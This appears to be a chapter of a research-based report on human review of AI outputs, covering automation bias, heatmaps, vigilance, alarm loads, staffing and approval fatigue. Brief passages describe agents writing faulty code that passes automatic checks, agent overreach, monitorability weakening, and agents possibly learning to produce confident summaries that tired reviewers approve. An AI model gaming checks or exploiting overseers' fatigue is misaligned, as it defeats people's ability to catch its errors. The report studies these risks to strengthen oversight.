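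The planner's weight is 20/40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it entirely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way toward the advice on average, although going halfway is generally rational when the advice is independent and well meant. A high weight therefore doesn't prove bias, but it is a problem when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

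Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall. But experts who had been right alone gave wrong estimates when the AI's estimate was inaccurate, at a rate of about 7%. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between two sittings. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

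Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calls "disuse". Frequent false alarms often cause disuse, which raises the false overturn rate. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may well lead them to overturn more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones, so a firm that measures only how many AI errors they catch can mistake general distrust for good judgement.

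### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

The usual screen shows the AI's answer straight away. This is fast, because the reviewer only has to check a proposal, but it also anchors the reviewer's judgement to that proposal. The alternative is to hide the answer until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. Other cognitive forcing functions make the reviewer wait a few seconds for the AI's answer, or click to request it.

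Judging first also produces better data. Agreement between the reviewer and the AI means more if the reviewer had not seen the AI's verdict. The agreement rates in the Utah pilots were weak evidence because reviewers had seen it. Learned deferral also needs independent verdicts. However, the reviewer must then judge every case in full. That may take five seconds for a photograph of a weld, but for a reply to a customer the reviewer has to work out the answer from scratch, so the AI saves little work. A firm could have reviewers judge first only on a random share of cases and on those with the most at stake.

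People can also be slow to give up an answer they have committed to. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers in the United States to sort blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". They chose a category, then saw the AI's choice and could switch to it if the two differed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Workers in the control group were right 55% of the time before they saw its answer and 79% afterwards. They would have reached 85% by always taking the AI's answer, but they kept their own in 36% of disagreements. Having reviewers judge first is a good safeguard when they know things the AI does not, but it can lower accuracy when the AI is much better than they are, as it was here.

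The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many review screens let reviewers accept an output with one click but require them to fill in a form to reject it. Asking for a short reason in both cases, or in neither, would remove this imbalance.

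### When someone can see how often the reviewer follows the AI

Almog mainly tested whether workers use AI advice differently when an evaluator can see them using it. An HR specialist scored all the workers, and a higher score improved their chance of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw only final accuracy for 150 workers, and for the other 299 also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task.

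Workers whose reliance was visible switched to the AI's answer on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% in the other group. Their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%, and 18.5% of them beat the AI's 85% accuracy, compared with 24.7%. This last difference is less certain than the other two, because chance alone would produce a gap that large between groups of this size more than one time in ten.

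The watched workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also didn't get better at choosing which advice to reject. When Almog simulated undoing 14% of the control group's switches at random, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as it had for the watched workers. The workers seem to have feared that following the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement, and they judged others that way too. When some of them later rated other workers' records, they marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer.

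A factory could easily create the same pressure with a dashboard that shows supervisors how often each inspector overrules the AI. If managers read a high figure as diligence, inspectors have a reason to overturn correct outputs. Visibility might help where reviewers accept too much, but this experiment gives little support for that, since being watched did not make the workers more selective. Supervisors would do better to track both the catch rate and the false overturn rate.

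### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is easy to display and can help a reviewer decide where to look harder. It is also a hard baseline for more elaborate explanations to beat. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment, published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The teams of people and AI were no more accurate with explanations than with just the AI's answer and its confidence.

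The accuracy figure has to describe the cases the reviewer sees. In the earlier worked example, the AI was wrong in 3% of all cases but in 18% of those that the routing rule sent to a person. A "97% accurate" banner would be true of the whole system but badly misleading about the reviewer's queue. A score for each case avoids this problem if it is calibrated and the reviewer knows how to read it. A reviewer who has not learned that anything below 90 is suspect would find a score of 88 out of 100 reassuring.

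*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a literature review, found 53 studies that prominently featured explanations or displays of uncertainty, with both good and bad effects.

### Heatmaps in an electronics factory

For images, the most common explanation is a heatmap, a layer of colour over the regions that most influenced the AI's output. The best factory evidence for heatmaps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, with workers who knew the products and had almost 14 years' experience on average.

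Each worker judged 200 images of printed circuit boards, 28 of which showed faulty boards with missing, wrong or damaged components. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image. All of them saw the AI's quality score, from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a fault and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often it was wrong. Senoner and colleagues randomly chose some workers to also see a heatmap of the suspected fault. Of the 56 workers, six ran out of time and two approved every board, which left 48 workers and 9,600 assessments.

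The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound boards that a worker approved and the share of faulty boards that the worker rejected. A worker who approved every board would have an ordinary accuracy of 86% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Workers with heatmaps averaged 96.3% and those with only the score averaged 88.6%, a difference of 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps also found more of the faulty boards, 93.0% compared with 82.0%, and were no slower.

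Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 8.3. The table gives the results of both experiments, with error counts calculated from the published rates.

| | AI alone | Person with score | Person with score and heatmap |
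|---|---|---|---|
| **Circuit boards (200 images)** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Faulty boards found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong AI outputs corrected | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct AI outputs overturned | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Errors remaining | 5 | about 13 | about 3 |
| **Chest X-rays (50 images)** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with lesions found | 71.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
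| Wrong AI outputs corrected | – | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Correct AI outputs overturned | – | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Errors remaining | 5 | about 14.5 | about 10.5 |

The factory workers who saw only the score made the AI's results worse. They corrected most of its five errors but overturned about 13 of its 195 correct outputs. Under the break-even condition from the previous section, review improves these results only if the catch rate is more than 39 (195/5) times the false overturn rate. The ratio was about 13 with the score alone and about 69 with the heatmap.

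The advantage over the AI alone is much smaller than the advantage over the bare score. About 73% of the workers with heatmaps beat the AI, but their average lead was only 0.7 points. They let through about two faulty boards in 28, as many as the AI did, because they caught nearly all of the AI's misses but approved about as many boards that it had rightly rejected. They did send fewer sound boards to scrap. The 96.9% catch rate rests on only five AI errors, the same five for every worker.

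The radiologists' results are less clearly a success for oversight. Heatmaps made radiologists less likely to overturn correct outputs, but they also corrected fewer of the wrong ones and found no more lesions. Both groups of radiologists made more errors than the AI alone. However, they also found lesions in more patients than the AI did, and a hospital may reasonably accept several false alarms to achieve that.

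The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show what the AI itself added. Senoner and colleagues also point out in the preprint that 14% of the images showed a fault or lesion, a higher share than these workers would normally see. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a shift in which almost every board is sound and attention wanders. The benefit of heatmaps did not depend on expertise, though. Heatmaps also raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points when people recruited online did the circuit-board task.

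### Misplaced highlights in a simulated chocolate factory

A heatmap can mark the wrong place. Senoner and colleagues did not test this separately, but *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) did. In each of its two experiments, 30 people from a university's participant pool had five seconds per picture to decide whether any of the 81 chocolate bars in a mould was faulty. Before each picture, a message told them whether the AI had found a fault. In half of each experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

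The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that they could control its mistakes. Its verdict was right in 80% of trials, but in 10% a correct verdict of "faulty" came with a box around a sound bar while the fault was elsewhere. These are the error rates from the second experiment, which used only faults that were hard to see:

| What the AI did | Share of trials | Errors without box | Errors with box |
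|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault, box in the right place | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Found the fault, box in the wrong place | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Correctly found no fault | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Raised a false alarm | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Across all trials, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most of them were in the right place. The first experiment, which used a mixture of faults, had the same pattern with smaller effects.

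When the box was in the wrong place, the AI's verdict that the mould was faulty was still correct. Participants looked inside the box, saw good chocolate and often concluded that the whole mould was fine, so a faulty explanation led them to overturn a correct verdict. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault in 54% of these trials, compared with 75% without the box. Participants differed a good deal, and a few hardly searched at all.

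On these figures, adding boxes to correctly flagged moulds reduces errors as long as the boxes mark the right bar more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is rough, since people would probably stop trusting boxes that were wrong so often. It still suggests that occasional misplaced boxes are a poor reason to leave them out where a missed fault does little harm. Misplaced boxes are more serious in the inspection of brake parts, where they can draw the eye away from a crack.

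### Why studies of heatmaps disagree

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a classifier. Of these, 47 compared showing people a map with showing them no explanation. The maps helped in 55% of those studies, made no difference in 70% and hindered people in 30%. The figures add up to more than 100% because a map may help with some images and not others. They show how often an effect appeared, not how large it was. Most of the 68 studies used laypeople, and only about 9% used experts in the subject of the images.

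The maps were most consistently useful when people were examining the AI itself, for example to check whether it had learned to rely on a picture's background. They were much less useful when people had to classify the image, as an inspector does.

Much of the disagreement arises because some tasks are hard mainly because the reviewer has to find something, and others because the reviewer has to decide what it is. On a circuit board with dozens of components, finding the empty socket takes most of the effort. Once a heatmap points to it, a worker can check it by comparing the board with a picture of a faultless one. All the Siemens workers had such a picture. Several studies in Müller's review asked people to tell apart similar species of bird, or to guess a person's age from a photograph. Highlighting a bird's wing does not help someone who cannot tell one species' wing from the other's.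 *Trusting the Tool* cites research supporting this account, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone.

The maps also showed different things. The Siemens heatmaps marked where a board differed from a faultless one, which came close to answering the worker's question directly. A saliency map shows which parts of an image most influenced the classifier's output, and it can look much the same whether the classifier is right or wrong.

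Highlights seem to help mostly when the AI is right. Müller found this for image classification tasks, and the Siemens figures are consistent with it. About 95% of the errors that heatmaps prevented there were cases where workers would otherwise have overturned a correct output. This is a real benefit for an accurate system whose users distrust it, but it is weaker evidence that heatmaps help reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, and the radiologists' lower catch rate is evidence against that. A firm considering heatmaps should test them on its own parts, including cases where the verdict is wrong and cases where the mark is misplaced.

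### Written reasons

In customer support, the explanation is usually text. A language model can attach a fluent reason to any answer, including a wrong one, and the reason need not describe how the model arrived at the answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that these models advise on many subjects in the same consistent voice, so users who have no way to check a particular subject have little basis for judging the advice. A support agent who knows pumps well may be unable to tell when the model is unreliable on motor controls, because the prose sounds the same.

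The reasons an AI gives for its output should also be easy to check. Suppose the AI drafts a reply that tells a customer to replace a shaft seal. If it adds that "this error code typically indicates seal wear in units of this age", the agent can only judge whether this sounds plausible. If it instead shows the row for that code in the manual for the customer's model, the agent can read the row and check that the model number matches. The manual row takes up more of the screen and is less pleasant to read, but it can expose a mistake.

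### Plans, logs and reasoning from agents

The work of a language-model agent is harder to check than a single verdict. An inspector who doubts the AI's verdict on a casting can pick it up and examine it. Suppose an agent handles an order for that shaft seal. It reads the pump's serial number, finds the matching part, checks the stock, promises a delivery date and places the order. If it has matched the serial number to an older version of the pump, the customer will get the wrong seal even if every later step is correct.

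A reviewer who approves the agent's plan before it acts can still let an error through, because a plan to "identify the seal, check stock and order" reads the same whether the agent then identifies the right seal or the wrong one. The plan contains no serial number to check, and the agent may depart from it when a search returns something unexpected.

A log records what the agent did, but it is long, and its entries mostly show that each operation succeeded, even when the agent looked up the wrong pump. A log also doesn't draw attention to steps the agent left out, such as asking whether the customer had modified the pump, which makes errors of omission more likely. The agent can also rely too heavily on its tools, and a reviewer who trusts the agent then relies on those tools too. *Trusting the Tool* investigates over-reliance on tools by language models that use a scanning program to look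 for security flaws in software.

Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, and this text can reveal a mistaken assumption that the log does not. However, it may be becoming a less reliable guide. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make these systems possible to monitor are weakening.

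Reading all this material can take longer than placing the order by hand, and a reviewer with a queue will skim it. A better screen for the seal order would show the few facts the result depends on, each beside the record it came from: the serial number as the customer typed it, the pump version in the database, and the part number in the catalogue. Ordinary software should fetch those records directly, because a summary written by the agent would repeat its mistake. The screen should also appear before the agent places the order, when mistakes are still easy to correct.

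## How much a person can watch, and for how long

A screen that puts the right facts side by side helps only if someone reads it. An agent who compares serial numbers carefully in the morning may only glance at them by noon. Attention is a limited resource, like technicians' hours or spare parts, but it is harder to plan for because people watch less effectively late in a shift, and it is hard to see when a reviewer has stopped concentrating.

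### Watching for something that seldom happens

Research on watching began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why airborne radar observers missed more signals as their patrols went on. The observers, who were searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, were well trained and had every reason to try hard. In Mackworth's clock test, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to report its rare double steps. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies.

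Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare events the vigilance decrement. Its size depends on the task. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, presents results from three laboratories in which about 30 signals appeared per hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, after 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other. The National Academies chapter cites an analysis in which at least half of the decrement occurred within the first 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35 minutes. An operator who watches a monitor for two hours therefore spends most of that time at the lower level of detection.

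People do worse when events come quickly, or when they don't know when or where a signal will appear. They do better with sounds than with images, and with signals that last longer, up to about four seconds. The evidence on watching several displays is mixed. In one experiment with three displays, detection declined from the very first signal. In others, with 6 to 36 sources, it hardly declined over several hours, but people missed many signals throughout. Detection in a control room could therefore stay steady over a shift and still be low.

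Researchers disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, want more evidence before they report one, or stop looking. If they only want more evidence, they will miss more signals but also raise fewer false alarms. According to the review, there is some truth in each explanation, and several probably operate at once.

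### Rare faults, and why a better AI makes them harder to catch

Unlike a blip, a photograph stays in view until the inspector moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. But people also miss more targets in still images when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage check cited by *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of targets that people missed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, so experience offers little protection.

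*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It describes miss rates rising from 10% to 30–40% when targets become rarer and nothing else changes. On average, people became much more reluctant to report a target but no worse at telling targets from other objects. The size of this shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which suggests publication bias, and because more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

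This reluctance can reduce wrong rejections. Suppose an inspector finds 90% of faults and wrongly rejects 10% of good parts when faults are common. If faults become rare and the inspector demands more evidence, the standard model predicts that if detection fell to 65%, wrong rejections would fall to about 1.5%. This can reduce total errors when faults are rare, but it is still a bad trade if a missed fault costs far more than a scrapped part.

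Mind wandering may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, they said whether they had been thinking about something else. Participants missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the statistical models included mind wandering, the target's rarity explained little more. They also made more false alarms when their minds had wandered, which reluctance to report targets would not explain by itself. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some effect of its own, because their evidence against it was often slight.

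When a better AI makes errors rarer, reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of them. In the earlier example, an upgrade reduced the errors among 1,000 reviewed cases from 180 to 18. If the reviewers' catch rate then fell from 80% to 60%, they would miss about seven of the 18, instead of about four at the old rate. Under the same standard model, they would also wrongly change only about four correct outputs instead of 20. The service would still be much better than before the upgrade, when reviewers missed 36 errors. But if the upgrade had only halved the errors, to 90, the same drop in the catch rate would have left 36 uncorrected, as many as before.

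Rarity also distorts a firm's measurements. In the same example before the upgrade, about 1.3% of the high-confidence cases that had skipped review were wrong. If a reviewer checked a random sample of them, catching 60% of the errors and raising no false alarms, the reported error rate would be about 0.8%.

Chow's rule also implies that reviewers have good reason to check less when errors are rare. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking everything saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. The paper tested its predictions on an AI reviewer, which checked more as the stated error rate rose, although not quite in the predicted pattern. Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI may therefore not solve the problem.

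### Alarm rates in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants had to deal with limited attention long before they had AI. Their two main references are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA 191 gives these benchmarks for one operator in steady operation:

| Average alarm rate | Assessment |
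|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

ISA-18.2 similarly treats about six alarms an hour as likely to be acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. Under the standard, an alarm flood begins when an operator receives ten or more alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. These figures come largely from industrial experience rather than controlled experiments, and they don't account for how hard each alarm is to deal with.

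Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, a valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in the plant. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or about 25 times the rate that defines an alarm flood, and it left the operators no time to work out which alarms mattered.

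An AI that monitors many machines can use up an operator's attention even when nothing is wrong. If each of 2,000 pumps causes one false alarm a week, the control room gets about 12 an hour, which is already ISA-18.2's maximum for one operator. Inspection can have the same problem. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Machine Vision Maturity* reports that systems in car plants mistake natural variations for defects, and that operators "learn, rationally, to disregard" these false defects. Disregarding them saves time, but operators may then miss a real defect.

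### How many machines and how many reviewers

A simple formula from robotics estimates how many processes one person can supervise:

capacity = (time a process can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

If each process can run alone for 12 minutes and each intervention takes 3, the operator can attend to four others before returning to the first. The capacity is therefore 12/3 + 1, or five. This is an upper limit, since five interventions fill the whole 15-minute cycle. It assumes that the processes need attention in turn and that the operator can switch between them instantly. If it takes a minute to work out what each process has been doing, an intervention takes 4 minutes and the capacity falls to four.

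A better AI can be left alone for longer. If each process can run for 57 minutes without attention, the formula gives 20 processes, and a firm may be tempted to assign that many to one operator. The average workload is the same, but the operator knows each process less well and is more exposed to a single cause disturbing several processes at once. If a dip in the power supply disturbs five, the last has to wait 12 minutes. Many language-model agents are still left alone only briefly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

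Escalations to a support team call for a different calculation, because they arrive at random. At 120 an hour and 3 minutes each, they require 360 minutes of work per hour, or six people's full time. Six reviewers are not enough, though. They can never recover the minutes they lose when no case happens to be waiting, so the queue grows without limit. A standard queueing formula, Erlang C, gives the results for larger teams:

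| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Chance that a case has to wait | Mean wait | Cases that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86% | 61% | about 1.8 minutes | 12% |
| 8 | 75% | 36% | about half a minute | 1% |

The mean wait is the chance of waiting multiplied by 3 minutes and divided by the number of reviewers beyond six. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, that handling times vary randomly around their mean, that any reviewer can take any case and that no customer gives up. Escalations often arrive in clusters, for example after a faulty software update, so actual waits tend to be longer.

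The eighth reviewer looks idle a quarter of the time, so a manager trying to save money may cut the post. But if escalations rise by 20%, seven reviewers can no longer keep up, while eight can hold the mean wait to about 2.6 minutes. AI systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need different numbers of reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 400 cases an hour and 3 minutes per review, that is full-time work for 7.8 people compared with 5.9.

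Reviewers who cannot keep up may also shorten their reviews. If each case took 3.5 minutes instead of 3, the work would fill all of a seven-person team's time, leaving no room for more careful checking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. It warns that saturation can go unnoticed long before a particular failure gets through. A manager can see a growing queue, but not that reviewers are reading less of each case.

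### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the work they are least suited to. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. They then ask the same operators to watch the automatic system, which people do badly, and to take over when it fails and the process is hardest to control.

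Taking over from an automated system requires skill and knowledge that people maintain by using them. An experienced operator who has only watched for several years may be slow and clumsy at the controls. The operator also has less sense of what the process is doing, since much of that comes from having recently adjusted it by hand. Bainbridge noticed that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned by running the process manually, which their successors would never do. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

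Bainbridge's argument applies to judgement as much as to manual control. A maintenance planner who has accepted an AI's estimates for five years may no longer be able to recognise an absurd one from a vibration chart. Bainbridge gives a convincing reason to expect this, but she does not measure how quickly such skills fade or how much practice would preserve them.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

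In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to language-model agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's rapid actions and approve the risky ones. Repeated requests for approval lead to approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". People also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at judging it. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve.

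This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. It makes a good case that the components of the feedback loop exist, including automation bias, fatigue and early signs of skill loss. But it does not follow overseers for months to show that overseeing lowers their catch rate, so the loop is still a hypothesis, and the paper calls it "potential".

The evidence for approval fatigue is stronger. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission before it runs commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by Anthropic, reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a test with known dangerous commands is more informative. According to the developer site Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session,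 which is already very low, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was making the classifier the default, and long sessions may differ from short ones in more than the number of requests.

In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore show habit or haste rather than growing trust.

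Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people notice when an agent's work only appears to be correct. Thirty-six participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They made at least one further check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks the checks were generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given.

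A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. If the pattern is real, people overseeing a reliable agent would very quickly lose the caution that its last mistake produced.

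The same experiment also contains some evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent acts while a search engine only returns results, and because agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The improvement between rounds shows that people can learn to check better within a session, but it is still unclear whether they keep doing so over months of routine approvals.

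### Fewer looks at the Silverline factory

A trial at Silverline, a Turkish maker of kitchen appliances, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an operator is under less strain or is paying less attention. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that moves a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of cooker hoods. An AI marks suspected defects on a screen and sounds an alert, and the operator decides whether to accept the hood. A second robot runs functional tests.

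The time per quality check fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the number of operators at the station from three to one. Eye tracking recorded an 82% reduction in the number of times operators looked at the part. (The paper's summary calls this a reduction in viewing time, which is a different measure, since people can look less often but for longer.)

The operators' ratings of mental demand fell by a statistically significant amount, and they felt about as capable in their jobs as before. In interviews, however, some said they felt less directly engaged.

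The operators also did less checking, by design. The AI scanned every surface so that they could concentrate on the areas it marked. If the 82% reduction applies to each operator, and all three used to look at every hood equally often, operators now look at each hood about 94% less often.

Whether this lets more defects through depends on how many the AI misses, which Ünal and colleagues don't report. They put its accuracy at about 85% and say that most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook lit button icons for defects. They considered this acceptable for a pilot because the operator verifies every marked area. That check guards against false alarms, but an operator who looks only at marked areas will miss any defect the AI didn't mark. They also don't say how many operators they tested or compare the number of defective hoods that left the line before and after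 the change. The trial therefore provides good evidence of less strain but very little evidence about the quality of oversight.

Low strain is a common measure of success in this field. Rahman, Billah and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centered AI Task Management System for Cognitive Load Reduction*, had ten people try a prototype assistant for plant managers. Mental demand averaged 1.8 out of 10, but a reviewer who has stopped checking would also report low demand, and the study did not test whether people noticed wrong advice. It also had no comparison group.

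### Breaks, rotation, batches, fewer alerts and practice

Breaks have the best evidence behind them. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement, while urging people to be attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Such breaks take up about a tenth of working time, so staffing calculations have to include them. With these breaks, seven support reviewers do the work of 6.3 people, barely more than the six that the escalations require, and eight do the work of 7.2.

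Rotation replaces a tired watcher with a fresh one. AI-PRISM's *Task Analysis for benchmarking and design requirements*, from the European project behind the Silverline trial, notes that rest cures fatigue, while a change of activity relieves monotony and reduced vigilance. Since most of the decline occurs within half an hour, rotating operators once a shift is too late. But each change is also a handover, and the new operator may not know that one pump's temperature has been rising all morning. Rotation is also unlikely to help much with the rarity of defects, because the next person faces the same long run of sound parts.

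Batching means reviewing a set of cases together instead of responding to each as it arrives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for agents, because a person can judge related actions better when they appear together. In inspection, it lets a reviewer work in two concentrated 15-minute sessions rather than spend hours waiting for the next image. It only works for cases that can wait, so it is unsuitable for an overheating turbine.

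Filtering out false alarms saves attention and makes the remaining alerts more likely to be real. In the earlier inspection example, 19 of about 220 rejected parts were faulty, or 9%. A filter that removed half of the false alarms without losing a fault would raise the share to 16%. Choosing the right alerts to remove is difficult. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do with people who approved its actions as they came up. In the first randomised sample of 94 participants, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the people who approved actions individually. A filter also determines which cases reach a person, so a firm should check whether it hides dangerous cases as well as how many clicks it saves.

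The most direct way to counter skill loss is to practise without the AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, but neither she nor Mitchell and colleagues offer a trial showing how much practice is enough. An ordinary hour of manual work may also teach little about faults. If 20 parts in 10,000 are faulty, an inspector who checks 1,000 parts without the AI will see about two faulty ones.

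A better exercise would use a set of parts with many known faults and tell inspectors how they did. This may also help them find rare faults. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven ways to make people find more rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, presumably because it keeps confirming that nothing is there, so the feedback probably has to stop when the real work resumes. The bursts also increased false alarms, so a firm that starts each shift this way can expect to scrap or recheck more good parts.

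## Taking over a case from the AI

Escalation depends on timing as well as judgement, because some cases get worse while a person decides what to do. An inspector can set a doubtful casting aside because it won't change, but an overheating pump gets hotter while the operator reads the screen, and a customer who has had two useless replies gets angrier. Once something triggers the takeover, a person has to notice, find out what has happened so far, decide what to do, act, and then hand the case back to the AI or close it.

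The whole takeover has to finish before the harm occurs. Suppose a pump bearing will seize in ten minutes. If the operator takes one minute to notice the alert, three to understand it and one to decide, and the pump takes two to stop, the takeover lasts seven minutes and leaves three to spare. If the AI first spends four minutes trying to fix the fault itself, the pump stops a minute too late.

### Who starts a takeover, and when

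The AI, separate monitoring software or the person watching can start a takeover. Relying on the person alone worked badly in the pilot experiments for *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024). Remote operators followed a conversation between a user and an automated listener, and could step in when they felt it was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users thought the system no better than the fully automatic version. The researchers suspected that social norms had kept operators from interrupting, and added a message that appears when the system detects that a takeover is necessary.

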